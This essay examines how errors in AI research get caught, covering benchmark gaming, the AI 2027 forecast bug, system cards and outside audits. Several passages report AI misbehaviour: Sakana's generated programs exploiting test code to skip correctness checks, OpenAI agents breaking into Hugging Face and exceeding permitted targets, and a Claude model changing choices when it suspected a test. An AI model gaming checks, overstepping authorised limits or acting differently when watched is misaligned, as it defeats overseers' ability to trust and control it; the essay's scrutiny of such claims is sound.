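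For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts assess 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. About half (53.4%) offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Most defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. These figures involve some judgement, since experts who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately.

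All 445 papers had passed review at leading conferences. A reviewer can check whether a paper reports uncertainty in a minute and without special access, so reviewers of papers that omitted it either didn't check or didn't mind. Bean and colleagues didn't examine benchmarks published only as preprints, so those could be better or worse.

*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes a way to test validity with data. If several benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, models' scores on them should correlate more strongly with one another than with scores on unrelated tests. A benchmark that doesn't fit this pattern may be measuring something else, such as how well a model follows formatting instructions.

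Companies may have little interest in finding out whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) concluded that the benchmarks developers highlight serve marketing more than measurement. Many are supposed to measure knowledge or reasoning in general but mostly cover science and engineering subjects, especially mathematics.

### Which kinds of gaming could reviewers catch?

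Some ways of inflating a result are visible in the paper itself, while others leave no trace there.

| Way of inflating a result | Could a reviewer catch it? |
|---|---|
| Reporting a single training run | Yes, by reading the paper |
| Tuning rival methods badly | Often, if the paper states the settings |
| Leaving out unfavourable benchmarks | Partly, by asking for the missing scores |
| Changing how a standard benchmark is run | Sometimes, but may need a rerun |
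| Training on the test questions | Rarely, unless the training data are open |
| Publishing the best of many private variants | No, unless the company discloses them |

Reviewers miss many faults that are visible in a paper. Trosten's *Questionable Practices in Methodological Deep Learning Research* lists eight faults in how researchers test new methods, including reliance on a single training run, and finds them widespread in recent papers from a leading conference. The reinforcement learning papers that compared methods after only a few runs had the same weakness. These faults matter because many reported gains are small. *Ideas Should be the Center of Machine Learning Research* (2026) cites studies in which the winning model depended on the choice of test set, or in which random variation between runs was larger than the improvement.

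Checking how a company ran a benchmark takes more effort. OpenAI reported a score for its o1 model on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a system can fix real software problems. Alejandro Cuadron ran the test himself, got a much lower score and posted the discrepancy on X. In *Even good leaderboards may not be useful, because they are gamed*, Reiter accuses OpenAI of gaming the benchmark but accepts that its changes could perhaps be justified. Even if they were, OpenAI's score wasn't comparable with scores other people had obtained under different conditions. A conference reviewer could have asked OpenAI for details, but would have had to rerun the test to learn how much the changes affected the score.

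A reviewer of a paper about Llama 4 could have learned of the 27 variants only if Meta had mentioned them. Singh and colleagues found them by collecting data from the Arena over several months. They posted their findings as a preprint, and LMArena had promised reforms in response well before the NeurIPS conference that December. Conferences could make this kind of selection harder by requiring authors to state how many versions they tested, but they would have to trust the answer, and companies that don't submit papers could ignore the rule.

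### Fresh questions and supervised tests

The easiest fix for Chatbot Arena would be to publish every score. Singh and colleagues recommend this, along with a limit on private variants, such as three at a time. With three equally good variants and a standard error of 10 points, picking the highest score would add about 8 points instead of 20, and readers who could see all three scores could allow for this. Some companies might respond by testing less on the site and more in-house, where outsiders would see none of the results.

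Avoiding contamination requires questions that no model has seen. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends competitions, where organisers can keep part of the test hidden until the entries are in, as Kaggle does. The 2019 study found little overfitting in Kaggle's contests. But other researchers can't rerun a test while it stays hidden, and a single leak can spoil it.

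Wohnig and colleagues propose testing models under conditions closer to a supervised exam, and have built a prototype called PeerBench. Contributors write secret questions and publish a digital fingerprint of them in advance, so that any later change can be detected. Every model runs in the same sealed environment, which logs its answers. After each round, the organisers retire some questions and release them for inspection. Wohnig and colleagues accept that this takes more work than an open benchmark, and entrants would have to pay for the computing.

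Secret test questions are harder to protect when a model is closed. If a company runs the model on its own servers, as companies do for Chatbot Arena, it receives the questions the first time anyone tests the model on them. The organisers must therefore either replace the questions after one use or persuade the company to hand over a copy of the model.

Replacing questions is expensive because a precise test needs a lot of them. For a model that answers half of *n* questions correctly, the standard error is 50 / √*n* percentage points. With 500 questions that is 2.2 points, too large to separate closely matched models with confidence. With 10,000 it is 0.5 points, but few groups could afford to write that many difficult new questions for every round. The organisers would also have to adjust for differences in difficulty before comparing scores from different rounds. Those differences can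 be large even when people try hard to avoid them, as the new ImageNet test shows.

Wohnig and colleagues warn that secrecy also gives the owner of a private benchmark sole control over the questions, the scoring and who may take part. If an answer key is wrong, outsiders can't discover the mistake while the questions are secret. PeerBench would let outsiders see the questions after retiring them, but by then people might already have chosen a model based on the faulty score.

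## Case histories of errors in unreviewed AI work

When a claim is posted online without review, whether it gets corrected depends on who happens to look at it, what they can inspect and how the authors respond. The forecast AI 2027 is an unusually well-documented example because the forecasters published their code and argued with their critics in public.

### How AI 2027 got its dates

On 3 April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might become superintelligent in 2027, with research appendices and simulation code. By their account, hundreds of people, including Yoshua Bengio, reviewed the text before publication. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks.

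The dates rested partly on AI 2027's appendix *Timelines Forecast*, which predicts when a leading company will have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The simpler of its two methods extends a trend in models' time horizons, as estimated by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human. At a success rate of 80%, the best models in early 2025 had a horizon of about 15 minutes.

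The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, each chose the horizon that a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate was ten years and Jurkovic's was a month and a half. They then ran many simulations of how soon models would get there. In some, the horizon doubled at a steady pace. In others, to which Lifland gave a 45% weight, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, a pattern they called superexponential. If the first doubling takes *T* months, *n* doublings then take

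*T* × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / (1 − 0.9)

The central estimate for *T*, the time the first doubling takes, was 4.5 months. Going from 15 minutes of work to a month and a half takes about ten doublings, or 45 months at a steady pace but only 29 if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last. Reaching ten years of work from the same start takes about 16 doublings, or 72 months at a steady pace and 37 at the accelerating one. The simulations shortened all these times further, on the assumption that AI tools would speed up AI research.

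### A disputed curve

A computational physicist who writes as titotal published *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* on 19 June, 77 days after AI 2027 appeared. He had planned to ignore the forecast and wait for it to fail, but changed his mind when it kept spreading. He worked through the code, only about 300 lines, and Lifland checked the critique for factual errors before publication.

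Titotal mainly criticized the superexponential curve. As *n* grows, the formula above approaches *T* / 0.1, or 45 months. By then the model's horizon has doubled infinitely many times and is infinite, wherever it started. A Reddit user had already changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the simulation's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026. By the formula, that 60-billion-fold reduction delays Jurkovic's threshold by only about 15 months.

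Titotal also argued that METR's 11 data points couldn't show which curve was right. He fitted two accelerating curves to them, each with three adjustable parameters, and they matched the data about equally well. One reached an infinite time horizon by 2030, while the other reached a few months.

The forecasters agreed that many curves fit the data, but they defended the accelerating one in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (December 2025). They argued that an AI that is better than people at coding tasks of every length has an unlimited horizon, which steady doubling would never reach. They also expected long tasks to depend on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over from one task to the next. Doubling the horizon from 1,000 years to 2,000 should therefore be easier than doubling it from one minute to two.

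They thought the nanosecond test was unfair because anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under the same 10% rule, a model with a horizon of 15 nanoseconds would need about 16 years for its next doubling. This is a fair answer, but it doesn't justify the 10%. The argument about unlimited horizons implies that growth must speed up eventually, but it doesn't show that growth was already speeding up in 2025, or at what rate. When Lifland later estimated the difficulty of successive doublings without looking at what his answers implied, he concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons.

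The original simulations varied most inputs but kept the 10% fixed, although it strongly affects the result. Lifland's revised model let it vary. The two sides never settled the larger dispute. The forecasters said in December that they should have given the accelerating curve more weight. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) listed the disagreement among the "huge weaknesses" of forecasting from time horizons in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, and preferred a method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

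### A bug and a misleading graph

Other criticisms had clear answers. Titotal ran the simulation backwards and found it implied that AI research was already moving 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic had estimated that AI tools had sped up one part of that research, progress in algorithms, by 3% to 30%. Titotal blamed the mismatch on an unjustified equation.

The forecasters traced the problem to a bug. The simulation needed a multiplier for how much AI speeds up research, rising from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 when a superhuman coder arrives (Lifland's central estimates). If *p* is the fraction of the way there, the published code used

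multiplier = 1.1¹⁻ᵖ × 8.5ᵖ

Lifland had meant to apply this kind of growth only to the part above 1:

multiplier = 1 + 0.1¹⁻ᵖ × 7.5ᵖ

The two formulas agree at the start and the end but not in between. Halfway through, the published formula gives a multiplier of 3.06, while the intended one gives 1.87. For dates before the start, *p* is negative, and the published multiplier soon falls below 1, which would mean that AI tools slowed research. The intended multiplier never falls below 1. Correcting the formula made the median date for a superhuman coder nine months later.

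In their first reply, within days of the critique, the forecasters had said they hadn't looked deeply into this part of it. They also doubted that the critique would move their median much, though Lifland later added a note that it might. He and his colleagues paid titotal $500 under a bounty they had advertised for finding mistakes, and paid another critic, Peter Johnson, the same. After they dealt with both critics' points and made a few improvements of their own, the median from the time-horizon method with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to 30%.

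Titotal also found that the write-up gave a false impression of the second method, which began with RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. The forecasters had entered their own estimates of when models would master the test, but the write-up showed a curve fitted to models' scores, and readers could easily think that the curve set the date. The curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027, while Lifland's range ran to January 2031 and Jurkovic's began in August 2025. The forecasters clarified the text and left RE-Bench out of their next model. Titotal had at first wrongly written that the write-up didn't mention the forecasters' estimates, and he withdrew the accusation when they pointed to the table that listed them.

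The graph that most people saw didn't come from the model either. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, not 10%, and the graph left out the two oldest AI systems in METR's data. Kokotajlo and Alexander had both cited new AI systems that landed near its curve as evidence for their forecast. Well after the critique, the forecasters found that a separate bug had also given the curve the wrong shape. They apologised and added real simulation runs to the graph. They noted that the faulty curve predicted faster progress in 2025 than a typical run of the model did. Systems that landed near the curve were therefore ahead of the real forecast, and comparing them with that forecast would have seemed to give stronger evidence that superhuman coders were coming soon.

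### Would peer review have done better?

The economist Tyler Cowen wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Modeling errors in AI doom circles* that a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts vindicated his long-held argument that "AI doom talk needs traditional peer review and formal modeling". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, called this absurd on 24 June, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*. "This is the peer! This is the review!" he wrote. He thought checking had worked as it should, because the forecasters had posted their work, a qualified stranger had criticized it in detail, and they were fixing it.

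Titotal published his critique after 11 weeks, while a paper submitted to NeurIPS waits about 20 for a decision, which supports Mowshowitz's point about speed. Titotal also read the code and plotted what it implied, which conference reviewers rarely do. The hundreds of earlier readers hadn't prevented the errors, so more readers of the same kind probably wouldn't have helped. Someone who runs the code can still miss a lot. *The practical value of flawed models* was written by someone who had experimented with the code before titotal's critique appeared. That person distrusted the accelerating curve enough to set its probability to about zero, but missed many of the other problems.

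Cowen's case is stronger for the faults that readers could see without the code. The write-up contained almost no equations and gave no reason for choosing 10%. One of its arguments for acceleration was that companies now release models sooner after training them. Titotal pointed out that this would make recent progress look faster than it was, and the forecasters dropped the argument. A journal editor could have required changes like these before publication, whereas titotal could only suggest them. By then, almost a million people had visited the site, and many will never have seen the critique.

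Mowshowitz advised anyone who wants this kind of review to "Earn it with views." That worked for AI 2027 because it went viral, but it doesn't help a forecast with 500 readers. Even for AI 2027, the check depended on one physicist's spare time, and $500 is little pay for an analysis almost as long as the write-up it criticised.

### How the forecasts have fared

A badly built model can still forecast well, so the accuracy of AI 2027's dates is a separate question. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable quantities was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, with more data. The best score on a software engineering benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than predicted. Time horizons were growing 1.04 times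 as fast as in a typical simulation run that matches the story's pace of events, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the faulty graph. The forecasters graded their own forecasts, although outsiders can easily check most of these figures.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) introduced a replacement model that put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original had. In April 2026, the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

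The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given this less than a 4% chance. All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher, one that a company would prefer to the world's best human researchers, will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

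If they are right, the original dates will look better than the corrected ones. The bug would still have mattered, and the 10% would still lack a good basis. By the model's own logic, the bug made the forecast too early, though the model may have underestimated something else by a similar amount. Lifland and colleagues haven't settled why their later model was wrong. The November forecast is also still only a forecast, and it concerns a more demanding milestone than the superhuman coder in the 2025 forecast. It relies heavily on METR's estimate, and METR said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate wouldn't surprise it. If AI accounts for the same share of the acceleration throughout that range, AI's own contribution could be anywhere from about 1.2 to 2.4 times.

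Titotal's criticism of the structure therefore remains valid whatever happens in 2027. He said the evidence couldn't support precise dates, and the forecasters' medians have since moved by years in both directions. His advice to plan for extreme uncertainty also applies to people who were confident AI would develop slowly.

### Errors behind closed data

AI 2027's critics could run its code. Checkers took much longer over a paper that Google DeepMind posted in March 2022, widely known as Chinchilla after the model it introduced. The paper dealt with how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data. One of its three methods fitted the formula

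loss = *E* + *A* / *N*ᵅ + *B* / *D*ᵝ

where the loss measures a model's errors, *N* is its size and *D* is the amount of training data. If computing cost is proportional to *N* × *D*, the best model size grows in proportion to the budget raised to the power *β* / (*α* + *β*). The published values, *α* = 0.34 and *β* = 0.28, give a power of 0.45, which means that data should grow faster than models. The other two methods had given about 0.5, or equal growth.

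In April 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI published *Chinchilla Scaling*, a re-analysis. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they reconstructed much of it from a graph in DeepMind's paper. Their fit gave *α* = 0.35 and *β* = 0.37, which imply a power of 0.51, in line with the other two methods. They also noticed that the published margins of error were far too narrow. Margins that small would have required more than 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of the original researchers then acknowledged that the fitting program had stopped too early.

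The error did limited damage because the paper's best-known advice, to increase model size and data equally, rested on the other two methods. But people who used the published formula to plan their own training got the wrong balance of model size and data. This case is only partly one of unreviewed work. NeurIPS reviewed the paper in 2022 and gave it an award, as ICML did with the flawed privacy paper, and the error remained even though any reviewer could have seen that the three methods disagreed.

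A preprint on AI and scientific discovery posed a harder problem because outsiders could not tell whether its data were real. In late 2024, a doctoral student in economics at MIT reported that an AI tool had helped scientists at a large company discover 44% more materials. Two prominent MIT economists praised the work, and newspapers covered it. In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts with the two economists, who alerted the university. In May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the truth of the research, and asked arXiv to remove the paper. The student had also submitted it to a leading economics journal, but the warning came from an outside reader. Others continued to rely on the paper for about four months while MIT investigated in private.

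### Errors that anyone could test

On 20 February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the "AI CUDA Engineer", a system that writes low-level programs for graphics chips, and said that these programs ran 10 to 100 times faster than standard versions. Sakana released thousands of them, and people on X who ran them soon found that one supposedly very fast program was about three times slower than the standard version. Within a couple of days, Sakana admitted that some programs had exploited how the testing code used memory and so avoided the check on whether their answers were correct. The company thanked the users who had caught this and said it would revise its paper.

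Sakana's staff could have run the same test before the announcement. An improvement that large on heavily used software was reason enough to suspect the measurement, and outsiders needed little more than a suitable chip to check it.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. It withdrew three the next day because of a sign error, as Retraction Watch reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Assigning three reviewers to each manuscript would have required 2,166 reviews, many of them on specialised problems that few people could judge.

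Software can do part of this work. According to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer check the proof. The computer accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones, so it would reject an argument with a sign error. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code matches the one in the paper. About 400 manuscripts came without such code, so readers have to check those arguments themselves.

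### How long correction took

| Claim | Date of claim | First public correction | Who found the flaw | Were code or data open? | Was the original amended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027's timeline model | 3 April 2025 | 19 June 2025 | titotal, a physicist and blogger | Yes, the code | Yes, the text and graph; a new model followed |
| Chinchilla's third method | March 2022 | April 2024 | Epoch AI | No; Epoch reconstructed data from a graph | Apparently not, though one of the researchers acknowledged the error |
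| Sakana's speed claims | 20 February 2025 | Within about a day | Users on X | Yes, the programs | Yes, Sakana added a note and promised a revised paper |
| AI and scientific discovery | Late 2024 | May 2025 | A computer scientist, then MIT | No | arXiv withdrew it |
| Three of OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | 6 October 2026 | 7 October 2026 | OpenAI announced it | About 45% of all 722 had checkable proofs | OpenAI withdrew them |

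Corrections were slowest in the two cases where outsiders had neither code nor data. This fits the argument that openness makes checking easier, but five cases are too few to establish it, and the claims differed in other ways. Measuring a program's speed takes minutes, for example, but a false account of a company's laboratory might go uncorrected even if the author posted a spreadsheet.

Some of the dates also depend on what counts as a correction. Lifland had put a revised model on the AI 2027 website on 8 June, 11 days before titotal's critique, but hadn't announced it. For the MIT paper, the table gives the date of the university's statement, four months after someone first raised doubts. When a correction is made by amending the original, readers who don't return to it won't see the change.

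The bigger problem is that a table like this omits errors nobody has detected and favours famous claims, which attract more checking. Suppose each flawed paper has a 10% chance of correction each year. Of 100 such papers, about 19 will be corrected within two years, after an average wait of roughly one year. A table compiled at that point would contain only those 19 and would make correction look quick, although the average wait for all 100 is about ten years. Measuring the real delay would require choosing papers without knowing whether anyone had criticised them, then checking every one.

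## Claims by AI companies that outsiders cannot test

Secrecy may explain weak checking in AI better than the loss of peer review does. If a company withholds its training data or the prompts from a safety test, neither a conference reviewer nor a blogger can check a claim that depends on them. In the two case histories where correction took longest, outsiders lacked the data.

Most companies have never put the reports on their flagship models through peer review, so a decline in peer review can't explain any drop in how much outsiders can check in those reports.

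### What companies disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose about their flagship models. The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 cover the model and its tests, and 36 cover how people use it and how the company monitors that use. Seven companies filled in a report, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Companies could then dispute their scores or disclose more, which raised the average score by almost ten points.

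In the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, the final average score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 2023 average of 37. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

The 17-point drop from 58 exaggerates how much companies changed. More than half of the indicators were new, only nine stayed the same, and the researchers added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. The paper gives exact changes for eight of the nine companies that appear in both editions, and their average drop is about 6 points. Some scores moved much more, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM rose from 64 to 95.

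Some of the lost information is unrelated to scoring rules. OpenAI named its supplier of computing power in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta published a long technical report on Llama 3 but none on Llama 4.

Companies disclosed least about the size and make-up of their training data, earning 15% of the available points on average, compared with 25% for usage and 26% for computing power. The indicators on testing matter most for checking research claims. Twelve of the 13 companies published results on what their models can do, but only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that outsiders would need to rerun the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers can't tell from these disclosures how much that overlap inflated the scores.

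The index measures whether companies disclose something, not whether it is true. It also gives points for disclosing things like water use and organisation charts, which have little to do with whether a research claim is right.

### Why companies withhold it

Anthropic said that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary and that withholding it protected the company's competitive position. Google argued that figures for computing power, combined with other details, could reveal trade secrets and help attackers reverse-engineer its model. It also warned that describing its training data could help someone plant harmful examples in the data. Wan and colleagues also suspect legal motives, because copyright lawsuits discourage companies from discussing training data and a published risk assessment could help people who later sue over harm.

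IBM earned every point for disclosing its data and computing power, so companies can share these details. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which may demand this information before they buy. Its model cost about $10 million to build and probably gives rivals less to copy than the most advanced models would.

The risk of misuse is a better reason to withhold some safety tests. A set of prompts that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen is dangerous in itself. But this danger doesn't justify hiding how many prompts the testers used, how they scored the answers or how uncertain the result is.

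### The claims with the greatest consequences

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue that the most consequential safety claims are often the least reproducible. They call this an "evidential inversion", because researchers usually expect more evidence for more important claims. Their examples are claims that companies could use to justify releasing a model.

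| Type of claim | Example | What a checker needs | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | The model refuses 94% of harmful prompts | Prompts, scoring rules, model version | Prompts, instructions to raters, reason for the pass mark |
| Effect of safety training | Training cuts toxic output by 80% | Training settings, reward model, original model, test procedure | Reward model and test procedure |
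| Red-team test (a simulated attack) | The model gives no help with weapons above a set threshold | Procedure, scope, threshold and the reason for it | Procedure and the reason for the threshold |
| Control | The model refuses 99% of jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, the model's written principles, scoring rules, model version | Jailbreaks and scoring rules |
| Overall risk | The model poses little risk to critical infrastructure | Scope, method, scoring rules, testers' qualifications | Detailed method and independent access |

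In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models. Outsiders can examine the reasoning but have seen little of that experience. The report includes Claude's review of the assessment, but this review is not independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ranked the types of claim by judgement and didn't count how many real claims outsiders could reproduce. The transparency index gives their ranking only mixed support. Four companies published risk results when they released their models, and one of them, IBM, made its tests reproducible, compared with two in twelve for tests of ability. These numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the main difference between risk and ability claims is that most companies published no risk results at release.

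Their remedy is for NeurIPS to make authors list every safety claim in a paper and choose one of three levels of disclosure for each:

- **Public.** Authors release the prompts, code, scoring rules and model version, and may state the claim at full strength. This is the default.
- **Controlled.** If publication would be dangerous, authors show the material to a confidential panel, which publishes its verdict with the paper.
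- **Restricted.** If even a panel can't see the material, authors may mention the result as background but can't use it to argue that a model is safe enough to release.

The controlled level addresses the objection that some tests are too dangerous to publish. Medical ethics boards already examine confidential patient records in a similar way. To reduce the risk that panel members leak secrets or favour a company, Vishwarupe and colleagues would exclude people with recent ties to the company and log everyone's access. Another objection is that a model may behave differently in use than in a test. Vishwarupe and colleagues would require authors to state which version they tested and under what conditions, which discloses the uncertainty but doesn't reduce it.

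The argument that companies would take part is less convincing. Critics say that companies don't need a conference's approval and might stop submitting. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply that companies want the credibility of peer review, and that a refusal to show evidence even to a confidential panel is informative. But a company can publish its safety claims on its own website, where NeurIPS has no authority. The panel would also start with at most five papers per conference, each taking 40 to 60 hours of work.

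### One system card, claim by claim

A system card is a company's published report on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), dated 3 September, has sections on tests by two outside groups, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and Apollo Research. A third group, the biosecurity specialist SecureBio, also tested the model. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra refused requests for help evading biosecurity screening even with the model's external filters switched off.

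| Subject | Who could check it? |
|---|---|
| Medical advice, on a test called HealthBench | Any customer, because OpenAI has published the questions and scoring rules |
| Refusal to help evade biosecurity screening | SecureBio confirmed some refusals before release |
| Unintended goals and deception | UK AISI and Apollo Research ran tests of their own |
| Whether the model's written reasoning reveals misbehaviour | UK AISI ran tests of its own |
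| Staying within authorised limits | OpenAI built and ran the test |
| Forecasts of misbehaviour, from simulations of the company's internal coding work | Readers must trust OpenAI, which holds the records |
| Gaming of tests during training | Readers must trust OpenAI, because outsiders don't see the training |

So a reader could rerun very few of the tests that matter for safety. Outside testers checked more, but a deception test run by Apollo Research doesn't confirm every claim OpenAI makes about deception.

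Readers can't rerun OpenAI's test of whether its models stay within authorised limits, so they can't settle questions that the reported results leave open. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI then built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its permitted target. When it launched GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that the older GPT-5.6 Sol had gone beyond its target 48% of the time "without production safeguards" and that the new model had done so in 0% of cases. OpenAI didn't say there whether the new model also ran without safeguards. If it had them, they might account for some of the improvement. The number of attempts matters too, since zero failures in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of 3%.

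Readers may notice that a card lacks information but be unable to supply it themselves. In its November card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported that in 43% of the transcripts from an automated audit, the model treated the situation as a test and this affected a real choice. Anthropic measured this with tools that examine the model's internal activity. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong user cheema (2026) objected that the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result.

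The effect on the measured rate of misbehavior might be modest. If the model misbehaved in 1% of all the transcripts but never in the 43% where the tools detected that it suspected a test, its rate in the rest would be 1% / 0.57, or about 1.8%. The true rate could be much higher if the tools missed many such cases, and only someone with access to the model's internals could find out.

Companies do correct their system cards, sometimes quickly. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview records that, a day after publication, the company removed a quotation that came from a different model. It also corrected its summary of findings by Eleos AI Research, an outside group, to match the latest version of the group's report. Few conference papers are corrected so quickly and visibly. But outsiders can't prompt a correction to a test if they haven't seen the questions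 or the answers.

### What reviewers could and couldn't verify

Suppose a company submits a paper reporting that its model refuses 94% of harmful prompts, but keeps the prompts secret. If the model refuses 99% of crude requests and only 49% of disguised ones, it would score 94% on a test where nine-tenths of the prompts are crude and 74% on one where half are. A reviewer can ask about the mix and reject the paper if the company won't answer, but can't verify the answer without seeing the prompts.

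Review can still loosen secrecy, as it did when DeepSeek added safety results to its R1 paper at *Nature*.

### Outside evaluators with private access

Outside evaluators can sometimes test what reviewers can't. On 26 October 2026, three weeks before the release of GPT-6.2 Astra, SecureBio got access to the model, including versions that customers never receive. With the external filters off, an early version rarely refused requests on SecureBio's screening-evasion test. SecureBio reported this, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so the flaw was in a backup safeguard that ordinary customers couldn't have tested separately.

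SecureBio delivered its final report to OpenAI 18 days after getting access, far sooner than a conference decides on a paper. The public didn't see the report until 2 December, 15 days after the model's release. SecureBio found the model highly capable in biology. This fits OpenAI's "High" biological and chemical rating, reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). SecureBio's tests can't confirm OpenAI's separate ratings for cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

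In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose turning such evaluations into regular audits of whole companies. They define four levels of assurance. The best current practice reaches only the first, at which auditors rely heavily on information from the company. Auditors at the second level would see more private material and examine the company's wider practices. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception, but Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

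For now, companies decide which evaluators to admit, and they can influence what those evaluators examine, when they do it and what they publish. A company could therefore invite scrutiny where it expects to do well. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties and that companies no longer be able to seek out a lenient auditor. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate AI systems, so they stand to benefit from demand for audits.

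### Open release

Anyone can test an openly released model without the company's permission, as Cisco did with R1. But the weights don't show what data the model was trained on. Wan and colleagues found that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all scored below the average despite releasing their models' weights, and that only IBM released the code to train its model. Unlike the other remedies, open release also lets people remove a model's safeguards, and the company can't take the model back once people have downloaded it.

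| Question | Peer review | Outside evaluator with private access | Open release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the conclusion follow from the reported results? | Yes | Yes, if the company agrees to that scope | Yes, if the results are public |
| Can someone else get the same score? | Only if reviewers rerun the test, which they seldom do | Yes, with the same model version and test | Yes, with the weights, code and prompts |
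| Had the model seen the test questions? | Not without the training data | Only if access includes the training data | Only if the company releases the data too |
| How does the model behave without its external filters? | Not from the paper alone | Yes, if the company supplies that version | Yes |
| Did the company leave out bad results? | Reviewers can ask but can't verify the answer | Perhaps, with internal records and staff interviews | No, because the weights contain no record of earlier tests |

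The last row covers selective reporting such as Meta's private testing on Chatbot Arena. A journal could require an outside evaluator's report before publishing a safety claim that depends on secret data. The evaluator could confirm that the evidence exists, and reviewers could judge whether the claim follows from it.

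## Studies that could settle the question

Whether preprints and blogs have weakened self-correction in AI research depends on how many papers contain serious errors, how many of those errors reviewers catch, and how long the rest go uncorrected. Five kinds of study would measure these things more directly than existing experiments and case histories do.

| Study | What it measures | Result that would support critics of preprints | Result that would support publishing first |
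|---|---|---|---|
| The same audit of papers from every year since 2012 | Whether errors have become more common or last longer | Errors last longer in recent papers | Errors last no longer than they used to |
| An audit of matched reviewed and unreviewed papers | The difference in their error rates | Unreviewed papers have clearly more serious errors | The rates are about the same |
| A comparison of papers just above and just below ICLR's acceptance line | What acceptance adds once reviewers have read a paper | Accepted papers end up with fewer errors | Both groups end up with the same number |
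| Errors planted in authors' submissions, with their consent | The detection rate | Reviewers catch a large share | Reviewers catch very few |
| Time from publication to first correction | The correction rate | Errors last longer in unreviewed papers | Errors last no longer in unreviewed papers |

Expert time would be the main cost of all five studies. ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), offered its reviewers an average of about $300 a review, according to the Alignment Journal, a new journal from the same organisers. At that rate, having two experts audit a paper would cost about $600.

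### The same audit for every year since 2012

To test whether the field has got worse at checking its claims, auditors would take a random sample of AI papers from each year since about 2012, when far fewer researchers posted preprints. They would judge every paper by the same rules, without knowing its date. The sample would have to include preprints and company reports as well as conference papers.

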